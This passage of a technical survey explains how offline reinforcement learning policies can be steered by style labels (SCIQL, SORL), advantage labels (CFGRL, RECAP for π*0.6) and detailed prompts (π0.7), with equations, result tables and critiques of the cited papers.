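SCIQL labels a short window around each moment, so the style can change during an episode. The labeling programs use only the current step for speed, 11 steps to detect turns and up to 51 to estimate the radius of a curve. For a simulated humanoid, one program uses head height to distinguish lying, crouching and standing. For the halfcheetah, another divides the range of speeds into three equal bands.

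### Reaching a style from somewhere else

The simplest way to use these labels is conditioned cloning, which predicts each recorded action from the state and the label at that moment. It has no example to follow when the data never pairs the current state with the requested style. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, warns that errors and chance events can lead a policy into such combinations. For example, if an operator asks a humanoid lying on the floor to run fast, it should first stand up, but no action recorded on the floor has the label "fast".

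SCIQL treats a style as something to reach and then maintain, much as a goal-reaching policy treats a place:

1. For each recorded action, the program draws a style z at random from the labels in the whole data set. An action on the floor can therefore be paired with "fast".
2. The action earns a style reward of 1 if its own label is z, and 0 otherwise.
3. Implicit Q-learning estimates Q(s, a, z) and V(s, z), with this reward in place of the task's reward.
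4. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high style advantage, Q(s, a, z) − V(s, z).

Ideally, the style reward would be the probability that the behaviour around an action has style z. That probability depends on what the policy does next, which changes during training, so Petitbois and colleagues estimate it from the recorded behaviour instead. When the same state and action appear under different labels, the zeros and ones average out to this estimate. They also tried three neural networks that estimated the probability directly, but one only matched the zeros and ones and two did worse.

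The value function allows stitching, as in the earlier example of trips from A to C. A robot asked to move fast can learn to go from slow to medium speed and then to fast, even if no single trajectory contains both changes and the first earns no style reward. The robot misses a reward at each timestep outside the requested style, so speeding up immediately has a higher value than waiting.

### Letting the score count when the style allows it

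Several actions may suit the requested style equally well, and the operator would then prefer the one that earns more reward. SCIQL trains a second pair of value functions on the ordinary task reward, which gives a task advantage Aʳ alongside the style advantage Aˢ. Adding the two would let a large gain in score outweigh a loss of style. Gated advantage-weighted regression combines them as

$$\xi = A^{s} + \sigma(A^{s})\,A^{r}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

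and weights each recorded action by exp(βξ), where β is usually 3. The function σ is the gate. It is close to 1 when an action helps the style and close to 0 when it harms it.

In an invented example, a crouching humanoid has the label "low" and earns reward for speed. It can either keep crawling or stand up and run.

| Action | Style advantage | Task advantage | Plain sum | Gate | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
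| Crawl on | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Stand up and run | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | −1.52 |

The plain sum favours standing up. With the gate, the policy copies crawling about 5,800 times as strongly as standing up, if both actions are equally common in the data. Because the gate never closes completely, the policy would still favour standing up if its task advantage were above about 28. Scaling the two advantages to similar sizes makes this unlikely.

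### How well the policies kept to a style

Petitbois and colleagues tested every label with five training runs (seeds) and ten episodes per run. They measured the share of time steps that the labelling program assigned to the requested style. The table gives this share in percent, averaged over all labels for each data set.

| Data set | Cloning without labels | Conditioned cloning | Relabelling without values | SCIQL |
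|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, drawn on the spot | 29.1 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| Circle, after moving to a position | 29.1 | 58.9 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| halfcheetah-fix | 30.0 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| halfcheetah-stitch | 30.0 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 78.0 |
| halfcheetah-vary | 30.0 | 52.0 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| Simple humanoid | 50.0 | 89.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Complex humanoid | 33.3 | 47.1 | 33.2 | 83.5 |

The first column shows the result of having no control. If a policy behaves the same way under three labels that cover every possibility, its three shares add up to 100% and average 33.3%. On the complex humanoid task, where the body starts on the floor, conditioned cloning scored only about 14 points above that baseline, compared with 50 for SCIQL. Yang and colleagues' weighting averaged 44.6% on this task.

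Relabelling without values pairs each action with a style that occurs later in the same trajectory, then trains the policy to imitate the action when given that style. This helped in most cases, but it did worse than conditioned cloning on halfcheetah-vary and the complex humanoid, where the recorded style changes during an episode. On both data sets, it ended up close to having no control over style. If a robot runs slowly, then fast, then slowly again, an action from the fast stretch can get the label "slow" because slow running comes later. The policy then learns to run fast when asked to run slowly. SCIQL also pairs actions with styles from elsewhere, but its advantage weights favour the actions that reach the style soonest.

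Results differ widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On halfcheetah-stitch, SCIQL held the requested speed, body angle or body height at least 96% of the time, but the requested foot height only about half the time. A running robot has to lift and lower its feet at every stride, so it probably can't do much better. On the circle tasks, conditioned cloning matched or beat SCIQL for speed, turning direction and radius. An agent can adopt these styles immediately from anywhere, so random relabelling adds nothing. SCIQL reached the top score on them when it trained with each action's own label, but an engineer would have to know which styles can be adopted immediately.

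### Style against score

*Stylized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already combined styles with task reward in a method called SORL, which needs no labels. SORL alternates between sorting trajectories into a fixed number of groups and training one policy to imitate each group. It then improves each policy by giving more weight to actions with a high task advantage. On recordings from players of a mobile basketball game, SORL produced three policies that scored 83%, 67% and 33% of their goals from the restricted area near the basket. Nobody chose these styles beforehand, so an operator has to watch each policy to find out what it does.

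For a fair comparison, Petitbois and colleagues gave SORL the same labels as SCIQL. The adapted version weights a recorded action by

$$p(z|s,a)\,e^{\beta A^{r}},$$

where β sets the importance of the score. A large task advantage can overwhelm the style term. With β = 3, an action that has only a 5% chance of being "slow" but a task advantage of 2 gets a weight of about 20. One that is almost certainly slow, with a task advantage of zero, gets a weight of about 1.

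The table shows the share of time the agent spends in the requested style and the normalised task score. "Score first" is a version of SCIQL in which the task advantage takes priority over the style.

| Policy | halfcheetah-vary: style | Score | halfcheetah-stitch: style | Score | Complex humanoid: style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORL, β = 0 | 46.7 | 35.9 | 48.4 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 5.1 |
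| SORL, β = 1 | 37.0 | 79.0 | 41.1 | 81.3 | 25.4 | 29.7 |
| SORL, β = 3 | 31.1 | 82.6 | 42.1 | 78.3 | 23.5 | 27.1 |
| SCIQL, style only | 78.9 | 50.6 | 78.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| SCIQL, gated | 77.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 90.8 | 15.9 |
| SCIQL, score first | 41.8 | 84.6 | 33.8 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 41.0 |

SORL with β = 1 scores higher than gated SCIQL on all three data sets, but it does so by largely giving up control over style. On halfcheetah-vary with speed labels, it scored 88.2 and ran at the requested speed 33.3% of the time, the same rate as a policy that ignored the label. Gated SCIQL scored 50.7 and ran at the requested speed 96.9% of the time. Its score is lower partly because the task rewards fast running, so a robot that runs slowly on request earns less reward.

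The gate raised the score on every data set and usually reduced the style share only slightly. The exception was halfcheetah-stitch, where the style share fell from 78.0% to 60.8% overall and from 96.3% to 47.6% for speed labels alone. That data set contains the halfcheetah-fix recordings cut into shorter pieces, and the gate left the style intact on the uncut version. The cuts probably distorted the learned values, though the paper doesn't explain the drop. An engineer would need to check the style again after adding the task reward.

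Score and style don't always conflict. On the simple humanoid task, SORL's style share rose from 79.4% to 99.1% when β went from 0 to 1. According to the project page for *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, SORL had difficulty keeping the body standing from the labels alone, and the sprinting reward helped because sprinting requires standing. On the complex humanoid task, the gate improved both style and score.

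The engineer chooses between these versions before training. At deployment, the operator can change the style but not how much score the agent gives up to follow it.

### One style at a time

Each SCIQL policy learns a single criterion, such as speed or height. An operator can make one policy go slowly and another stay low, but can't make either do both. An engineer could define "slow and low" as one label, but each added criterion multiplies the number of labels and leaves fewer examples of each. Petitbois and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

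Zhan and colleagues trained policies on several criteria at once, using a learned model of the environment to penalise movements that didn't match their labels. Their basketball policy matched the requested labels for two criteria 93% of the time. With five criteria of four labels each (1,024 combinations), it matched all five 55% of the time, compared with 21% for the best alternative. The simulated cheetah was harder to control: its policy matched both labels 54% of the time with two criteria, and all three 40% of the time with three.

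*UBCL* (2025) describes game agents that receive a list of target behaviours. The agents kept to the general character of each requested style but sometimes missed a target when the game's resources ran short or players' goals conflicted. A policy trained only to maximise its score settled on a single way of playing.

### What the labels can and can't express

Someone has to write the labelling program before training, so an operator can't request a style that nobody foresaw. Labels like "aggressive" are harder to compute than speed or height, so Zhan and colleagues suggest building them from simpler ones, such as top speed, distance to the nearest opponent and number of fouls. Because the same program labels the data and grades the policy, a high score shows that the policy satisfies the program's definition, which may differ from what a person would call crouching or careful.

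Petitbois and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly replacing some of those in halfcheetah-fix. With 20% of the labels wrong, the other methods lost all control. SCIQL with 60% wrong still followed speed and angle labels better on average than the others did with none wrong. Its alignment fell towards zero once more than two thirds were wrong. With three possible labels, the correct one is no longer the most common beyond that point, so the policy learns to follow the wrong ones. Random errors partly cancel out, but the policy would learn a consistent mistake in the labelling program.

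All the SCIQL experiments took place in simulation. The halfcheetah data came from policies trained to show particular speeds, heights and angles, which gave the method clear examples of most of the styles it had to learn. Recordings of people would probably show styles less clearly.

Petitbois and colleagues warn that labels describing people also bring risks of misuse. The labels may carry the cultural or demographic biases of whoever defined them, and the policy could then reproduce or amplify discriminatory behaviour. An agent could imitate the style of a particular person, group or institution to deceive, which the researchers call behavioural forgery. Labels inferred from someone's behaviour might also reveal that person's habits, abilities or demographic traits. The researchers recommend careful label design, bias audits, restrictions on imitating identifiable people, and consent before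 anyone models an individual user's style.

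## Conditioning on better-than-average actions: CFGRL and π*0.6

In SCIQL, the operator chose a style, and the training weights favored better actions. Quality can also be an input. Each recorded action then gets a label for whether its advantage was positive, meaning that it was better than what the recorded actors did on average in that state. At deployment, the operator requests actions with positive advantage. Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that advantages worked better as labels than returns did. A large part of the reason is that returns also depend on luck.

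Asking for above-average actions works in both of the one-step problems where return conditioning failed. In the gamble problem, the recorded actors averaged 0.5, so the safe action has an advantage of +0.4 and the gamble −0.4. A gamble that happened to score 1 is still labelled below average, because the label depends on the action's average result rather than its result that time. A policy asked for above-average actions therefore plays safe and averages 0.9, whereas one asked for a score of 1 averaged 0.1. In the rare-action problem, the advantages are +0.72 for the good action and −0.08 for the poor one, and a policy asked for above-average actions again averages 0.9, compared with 0.5 for return conditioning.

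The advantage label also rates an action separately from what came before and after it. In its announcement of the robot model π*0.6, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle that holds the coffee) at the wrong angle and later fails to insert it. A return label marks every action in the episode as part of a failure, while an accurate advantage identifies the grasp as the mistake.

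These benefits depend on good estimates of the advantage, so errors in value learning become a problem again. The operator also can no longer request a particular score, only better-than-average actions.

### Why favouring better actions improves the policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, turned this idea into a method called CFGRL. They start with a policy that multiplies the behaviour policy β by a function of the advantage:

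$$\pi(a|s) \propto \beta(a|s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big).$$

The function f must be non-negative and must not decrease as the advantage rises. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the case where f = exp(A/λ), and goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) is the case where f is the probability of reaching the goal.

Any policy of this form is at least as good as the behaviour policy. Suppose the agent uses the new policy for one action and then goes back to the recorded behaviour. Its expected return is

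$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[Q f]}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]} = V(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(Q, f)}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]},$$

so the proof only has to show that the covariance isn't negative. Draw two actions at random from β. The one with the higher Q has an f at least as high, so the product (Q₁ − Q₂)(f₁ − f₂) is never below zero, and the average of that product is twice the covariance. A single use of the new policy therefore does no harm in any state. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, then extends this to an agent that uses the new policy at every step.

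The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the product. It guarantees only that performance doesn't fall, so any improvement could be tiny.

### Setting the strength at deployment

Raising f to a power w gives a whole family of policies:

$$\pi_w(a|s) \propto \beta(a|s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big)^w.$$

Setting the guidance weight w to 0 gives the behaviour policy, and larger values favour better actions more strongly. Every policy in this family satisfies the conditions of the proof. In CFGRL, w can be chosen at deployment, unlike AWR's λ, which is fixed during training.

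It does so with classifier-free guidance, a technique that image generators use to make pictures match their captions more closely. CFGRL's policy uses flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. A network predicts the direction of each step, called the velocity. Training blends a recorded action a with noise ε to get (1 − t)ε + ta, and the network learns to predict a − ε from the blend, the state and the label. The label is hidden in 10% of the examples, so the same network learns both the conditioned policy and a plain clone.

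At deployment the program computes both velocities and combines them:

$$v = v_{\text{clone}} + w\,\big(v_{\text{better}} - v_{\text{clone}}\big).$$

The formula comes from the link between the velocity and the gradient of the log-probability of an action. Taking logarithms turns the product of β and fʷ into a sum, so their gradients add. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log f is the difference between the log-probability gradients of the conditioned and unconditioned policies. The program therefore doesn't have to train a separate network to judge actions. It amplifies the difference between the model's outputs with and without the label.

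When Frans and colleagues used CFGRL with a value function, they chose the simplest label, which is 1 if the estimated advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Zero and one stay the same when raised to any positive power, so fʷ = f, and in theory all positive guidance weights w should have the same effect. They acknowledge that this differs from practice, where raising w often improved performance.

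This is probably because guidance acts on noisy, half-finished actions. Such an action could still become good or bad, so its label is uncertain even if every finished action has a definite label, and the weight can sharpen the probabilities of the two labels. The network also blurs the boundary between the labels. The proof doesn't explain why a weight of 3 should beat a weight of 1 in this version, so an operator has to find a good weight by trial and error.

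### Results with a value function

Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL on nine single-goal OGBench tasks and on eight data sets from Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot arms. All methods used the same value function, trained by implicit Q-learning. CFGRL averaged about 37% on the OGBench tasks. AWR averaged 21%, or 28% with a diffusion policy, and flow Q-learning (FQL), which trains a policy directly towards high values, averaged 27%. On Robomimic, CFGRL averaged 56%, compared with 46% for AWR with a diffusion policy and 38% for FQL.

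However, FQL did better than CFGRL with one cube and in the ant's teleport maze, where it scored 37.5% against 19.2%. Results also varied widely between the four training runs, with standard deviations above 40 points on one task.

The researchers chose the best setting for each task and method. This meant training four policies for AWR but only one for CFGRL, which they then ran with five different weights. CFGRL saves a lot of computation this way, but comparing the weights still requires running the policy in its environment, which can't be done with only a fixed set of recordings.

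### Guiding a goal-reaching policy without a value function

When a policy is conditioned on goals, the data already contains the labels, and goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC) is the case where the guidance weight w is 1. CFGRL can raise w by comparing the GCBC policy with a cloned policy that isn't given the goal, so it doesn't need a value function.

The walkers leaving the hall, most of whom went east although west was the better way to the garden, show the effect. A request for the garden gives these results:

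| Guidance weight | Probability of going west | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 (GCBC) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 59% |

Guidance removes most of the gap between GCBC and the best possible success rate, 60%.

Frans and colleagues used a weight of 3 on all 17 of their OGBench tasks without images. They also tried a two-level version with subgoals, as in HIQL, and applied guidance to both levels. The table shows success rates in percent.

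| Task | GCBC | Guided | Two-level GCBC | Two-level, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze large | 74 | 77 | 75 | 57 |
| PointMaze giant | 4 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| AntMaze medium | 42 | 53 | 67 | 90 |
| AntMaze giant | 0 | 1 | 14 | 38 |
| HumanoidMaze medium | 8 | 19 | 23 | 64 |
| One cube | 8 | 11 | 26 | 46 |
| Puzzle 4×4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 17 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 41 |

The policies in all four columns use flow matching. An ordinary GCBC network averaged 9%, so switching to flow matching improved the single-level policy more than adding guidance did. Guidance helped the two-level policy more than the single-level one, perhaps because each action has a clearer effect on whether the agent reaches a subgoal a few steps away.

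Guidance also can't produce a route that is missing from the data, because a probability of zero stays zero when raised to a power. HIQL still does much better than the guided policies in the giant AntMaze, at 65%, although it received full states as goals while they received only positions.

Performance usually rose with the weight, but on some tasks it fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues suggest that the policy then strays too far from the data. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that collect new experience as they learn. Its method exaggerates the difference between a policy that sees the state and one that doesn't. Weights as high as 20 still helped on two simple tasks, but performance on the more complex simulated robots dropped sharply at a weight of 1.3.

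### RECAP: labels for a real robot's experience

Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation. Physical Intelligence then applied a closely related method, RECAP, to real robots on a much larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP in a paper named after the model it produced, π*0.6. The model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps images and text to movements and is built on a vision-language model. Its vision-language part has 4 billion parameters, and another 860 million generate joint and gripper commands by flow matching, 50 times a second.

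A separate, smaller model estimates values. People judge whether each episode succeeded, and the reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed episode. The value of a state is thus roughly minus the number of steps left until success. The value model predicts a probability for each of 201 bins that span the range of possible returns, and it learns to predict the bin that contains the actual return. V is the average over the bins, weighted by these probabilities.

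For an action taken at step t, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead and computes

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value model estimates that the robot is 400 steps from finishing and, 50 steps later, that it is 330 steps away. Then A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps.

This estimate doesn't completely remove the effect of luck. It uses the state that the robot happened to reach, so if a shirt falls into a convenient position by chance, the preceding action gets the credit. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes the same bias in methods that use the change in state value as the advantage.

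Luck matters more during the model's first stage of training, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, because RECAP saves computation at that stage by subtracting V from the return that the episode actually obtained. In the rare-action problem, such a label is positive exactly when the score is 1, so the policy would again choose the good action half the time. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisier, but found that it worked well with large amounts of varied data. *D&A* (2026), which follows RECAP's recipe, instead subtracts the same average from every return in the data set, so its "advantage" is just the return shifted by a constant.

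#### From an advantage to a line of text

RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label by comparing it with a threshold set for each task. In the first stage of training, about 30% of a task's data count as positive. When the model later learns from its own attempts, the share is usually 40%. For folding T-shirts and shorts it is only 10%, because the model already succeeded at that task but worked slowly, and a strict threshold selects the fastest movements.

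The model then receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", after the task instruction and before the actions. Training omits the label 30% of the time so that the model can also act without it, which makes guidance possible. At deployment the label is always "positive". Since the label is ordinary text, developers can add other descriptions beside it, as Physical Intelligence later did with π0.7.

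A person can take over the robot by remote control mid-task to correct a mistake, and RECAP marks every such correction as positive without using the value model's estimate. This assumes that people always correct well. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task and that the quality of corrections varies, so they use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own attempts to improve speed and finer details.

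#### Rounds of practice

The full procedure for a task is a loop:

1. The engineers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task, all marked as positive.
2. The robot attempts the task many times, with or without human corrections, and people judge the results.
3. The value model trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. The program recomputes the labels, and the policy trains on all the data with the new labels.
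5. The robot collects more data with the improved policy, and the engineers repeat steps 3 and 4.

Each round of training is offline because the data stay fixed while the model learns, but the whole procedure isn't, because the robot tries out its new policy between rounds. Those trials can reveal that the value model overrated some movement, a correction that a purely offline agent never gets. In steps 3 and 4, both models start again from their general pre-trained versions rather than from the previous round's, which helped prevent them from drifting.

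### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final policies with the same model after training only on demonstrations of each task.

| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Throughput | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | Up by 50% | Above 90% success after one round |
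| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, to under 10% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Doubled | About 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Throughput on box assembly fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so longer tasks seem to need more practice. In a longer run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. Physical Intelligence announced that practice also more than doubled the espresso success rate. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the failure rate halved to under 10%, implying an earlier success rate of around 80%.

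These figures measure how much the whole procedure helps. The policies before and after practice both received the "positive" label but learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the label's effect on the robot's behavior.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other training methods on the T-shirts and shorts task, using the same robot data. The alternatives were AWR and a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that raises the probability of actions with high advantage. RECAP achieved by far the highest throughput, and neither alternative clearly improved on the policy trained from demonstrations. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO training stayed stable only when the researchers limited it to very small changes to the policy.

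Differences in training data and starting model complicate the result. The alternatives used data that RECAP's policies had collected, which may have helped them slightly. But they started from the ordinary pre-trained model, which had not been trained with advantage labels, so part of RECAP's lead may come from its first stage of training. PPO was also designed for fresh data from the current policy, which was not available here.

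### Removing one fault from shirt folding

Practice can also target a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt flat on a table in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. They used a stricter definition of success, which required the robot to finish within 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

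Judges marked collar-down folds as failures, the value model learned to predict failure from the movements that led to them, and those movements got the label "negative", so nobody had to program a rule about collars. The same steps should work for any fault that people can recognise in the result and that the policy sometimes avoids by itself, since otherwise there would be no better attempts to label "positive".

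However, the paper's account of the data is inconsistent. The main text attributes the result entirely to reinforcement learning, without corrections or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. If the appendix is right, human examples of correct folding may have contributed to the result. The test also used one shirt in one starting position.

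The operator can't remove a fault this way at deployment, because a new definition of success requires new labels and more training. Even then, the fault may not be fully removed. The policy still learns from the faulty folds, under the label "negative", so it could probably still produce them if someone changed its input label to "negative".

### A threshold or a guidance weight

RECAP can use guidance but relies mainly on the threshold. Both make the policy more selective. The threshold does this during training by reserving the positive label for better actions, while the guidance weight amplifies the label's effect after training.

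A high weight is risky because it extrapolates beyond the recorded actions. Suppose that in some state the recorded movements carry the gripper 2 cm on average and the better ones 3 cm, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. The guided policy's average is then 2 + w cm, where w is the weight. At w = 1 it is 3 cm, but at w = 5 it is 7 cm, which may be further than anyone moved the gripper in that state. Amin and colleagues found that high weights push actions to the edge of what the model has learned and can make the robot's motions too aggressive. A strict threshold for counting actions as positive avoids this because those actions all come from the recorded data.

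Guidance on the flow-matching part of π*0.6 also leaves some of the model's output unchanged, because the model produces that output as text-like tokens, one after another. In the experiments that used guidance, the weight was moderate, at about 1.5 to 2.5.

An operator can change CFGRL's weight between episodes, but changing π*0.6's threshold requires another round of training. With π*0.6, the engineer therefore decides how selective the robot should be, rather than the operator.

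### Tests on fixed data in 2026

RECAP's results don't separate the effect of the advantage labels from the effect of new data. Several studies in 2026 kept the data fixed, and their results for these labels were less consistent.

#### Policies that ignore the label

Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, trained policies to take the advantage as an input instead of a yes-or-no label. On 20 OGBench tasks, a plain policy trained this way often produced equally good actions whatever advantage they requested. Raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the action less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Training did little to make the network use the label, since the loss gradient pointed in almost the same direction with random labels as with correct ones.

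Zhou and Levine trace part of the problem to the data, which usually contain only one action for any given state, so the network rarely gets examples of how the best action should change with the label. Their first remedy is to train one network to clone the data without the label and a second to learn only the correction that the label calls for. The second remedy is to sample extra actions from the clone and label them with the value function, so that each state has several actions of different quality. This relies on value estimates for actions that nobody took, although the clone keeps those actions close to the recorded ones. Both changes made the policy respond more strongly to the label and perform better.

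They also found that ordinary guidance is the wrong tool for a numerical label. If the label equals the advantage plus some random noise of variance σ², guidance towards a request y multiplies each action's probability by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(y-A)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With a request for 2, an action with an advantage of 3 is penalised as much as one with an advantage of 1. A higher weight makes the policy match the request more precisely, but doesn't make it prefer better actions. Their solution, contrastive guidance, takes the difference between a high request y₊ and a low one y₋. The squared terms in A cancel, which leaves

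$$\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(y_+-y_-)\,A}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This always grows with the advantage and has the same form as AWR's weights. The operator can now set at deployment what AWR fixes in advance with λ. *ROVE* (2026) does something similar with yes-or-no labels on a humanoid robot. It marks the top 30% of actions as positive and steers from the negative label towards the positive one.

Across 26 simulated tasks, with the same value function for every method, Zhou and Levine's policies did better overall than AWR, FQL and CFGRL. CFGRL usually lagged behind, which they attribute to its yes-or-no label treating a slightly better action and a far better one alike. Contrastive guidance made little difference on OGBench's varied data but mattered on the six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, where a request for a high advantage easily falls outside the data. Very large guidance weights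 still lowered performance.

#### Labels on real robots

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared RECAP's offline part with its own method on a pair of real robot arms that poured water and folded a towel. Its method labels progress from 0 to 1. Successful episodes and corrections get 1, actions that lead into a mistake get 0, and failed episodes get a value that shrinks towards the end. The table shows average success in percent. For the last column, a person disturbed each trial once, for example by moving an object.

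| Policy | Recovery episodes per task | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of successful demonstrations | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| RECAP, offline part | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| RECAP, offline part | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| RePO-VLA | 100 | 70 | 65 |

Each figure is based on only 20 trials, so the differences between the two methods amount to a single trial. The gain from more recovery data is much clearer.

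Liufu and colleagues also tested the label directly on the towel task, where the policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with the label at 1 and in 14 of 30 with it at 0. The label therefore seems to matter, but the policy still succeeded almost half the time when conditioned on the worst behaviour. Labels made a larger difference in training. A policy trained on the same mixed data succeeded in 70% of undisturbed trials with labels and only 20% without them. A clone of successful demonstrations alone succeeded in 40%, so adding failed attempts without labels made the policy worse.

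If the only aim is good behaviour, filtering out the poor data may work just as well. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared conditioning, weighting and filtering on three VLAs. Conditioning on the quality of whole episodes gave relative improvements in mean success over plain cloning of 1% for π0.5, 74% for SmolVLA and 8% for X-VLA. SmolVLA did best with conditioning, but filtering beat conditioning for X-VLA in all four matched comparisons.

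The labels can also become less accurate with more training, because RECAP's value model scores the same episodes it was trained on and may partly memorise how each one ended. *SimPT* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring each episode with a value model that wasn't trained on it and by smoothing the scores over time. In a real-robot task of plugging in an Ethernet cable, the better labels raised the number of successes from 18 to 24 out of 25 trials.

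Even accurate labels cover only the actions in the data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVOGO* that RECAP labels recorded actions, not those the current policy would generate. Their method samples new actions in recorded states, scores them with a value function and trains the policy towards the better ones. They report higher success than with the other offline methods tested, on three simulated benchmarks and one real task. But the method builds the preference for better actions into the policy's weights, so the operator has no quality label to set.

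## π0.7: steering a general robot model through its prompt

RECAP added one line about quality to a robot model's input, and the robot always ran with that line set to "positive". In April 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes a much more detailed input, which its developers call the prompt. The prompt can specify how long the task should take, how well the robot should do it and what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

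*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 5 billion parameters. Like π\*0.6, it combines a vision-language model, here Google's Gemma 3, with a smaller part that generates movements by flow matching. The model plans 50 steps at a time, carries out 15 or 25 of them, then plans again, so a changed prompt can take effect within about half a second.

The model learns by imitation to predict the recorded actions from the camera images and the prompt, without a reward or value function. As in return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL), a label can affect behaviour only through its correlation with actions in the recordings.

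### What the prompt contains

| Input | Source in training | Who or what sets it at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | People describe the task | The operator |
| Subtask text | People describe each segment of a recording | A second model, or a person coaching the robot |
| Subgoal images | Later frames of the same recording, and generated images | An image generator |
| Speed | Length of the episode, to the nearest 500 steps | Engineers, who choose the 15th percentile for the task |
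| Quality | A human score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | People mark the segments that contain an error | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Whether the commands were for the joints or the gripper's position | Engineers, for each task |

The developers call the speed, quality and mistake labels episode metadata. In one of their examples, the prompt for a robot peeling vegetables contains the subtask "pick up the peeler", a speed of 8,000 and a quality of 5. The speed is the episode's length in steps, so 8,000 specifies a 160-second episode on a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

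Hindsight relabelling provides the speed label and the real subgoal images with almost no effort, but people have to judge quality and mistakes. The quality score covers a whole episode, so it has the same weakness as a return. The mistake label is more like RECAP's advantage label because it covers only a segment.

Choosing the 15th percentile for speed sets a target faster than most of the recordings but not all of them. This avoids the extrapolation that very high target returns cause. Requests for speed and quality also seldom conflict, because faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes.

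Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the model can work without them. All the metadata are missing from 15% of examples, and each label is missing from a further 5%. As with RECAP, this allows classifier-free guidance, which Ai and colleagues applied to the metadata for tasks that need dexterity, with weights of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. Their formula adds the weighted difference between the conditioned and unconditioned policies to the conditioned one, whereas CFGRL adds it to the unconditioned one, so the equivalent weights in CFGRL's notation are 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2.

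### Pictures of the next few seconds

The text "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but a subgoal image can show this as seen from the robot's own cameras. In training, a quarter of the real subgoal images show the end of the current segment, and the rest show a moment up to four seconds ahead. This is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) with goals that are always close in time.

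With such an image, the model only has to work out which movement leads from the current view to the pictured one. Learning this is much faster than learning to act from text, so only 25% of training examples include images.

No future frame exists at deployment, so a separate model has to generate one. Ai and colleagues built this "world model" from BAGEL, an image generator and editor with 14 billion parameters. It receives the current camera images, the subtask text and the metadata, and generates the images the cameras should show when the subtask is complete. BAGEL's earlier training on web images covers many objects and phrases that the robot recordings lack. The program requests new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

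Each set of images takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100 processors, and the robot keeps acting on the old set in the meantime. The generated images can also differ from real camera frames, so Ai and colleagues included many of them in π0.7's training.

### Why mixed recordings need labels

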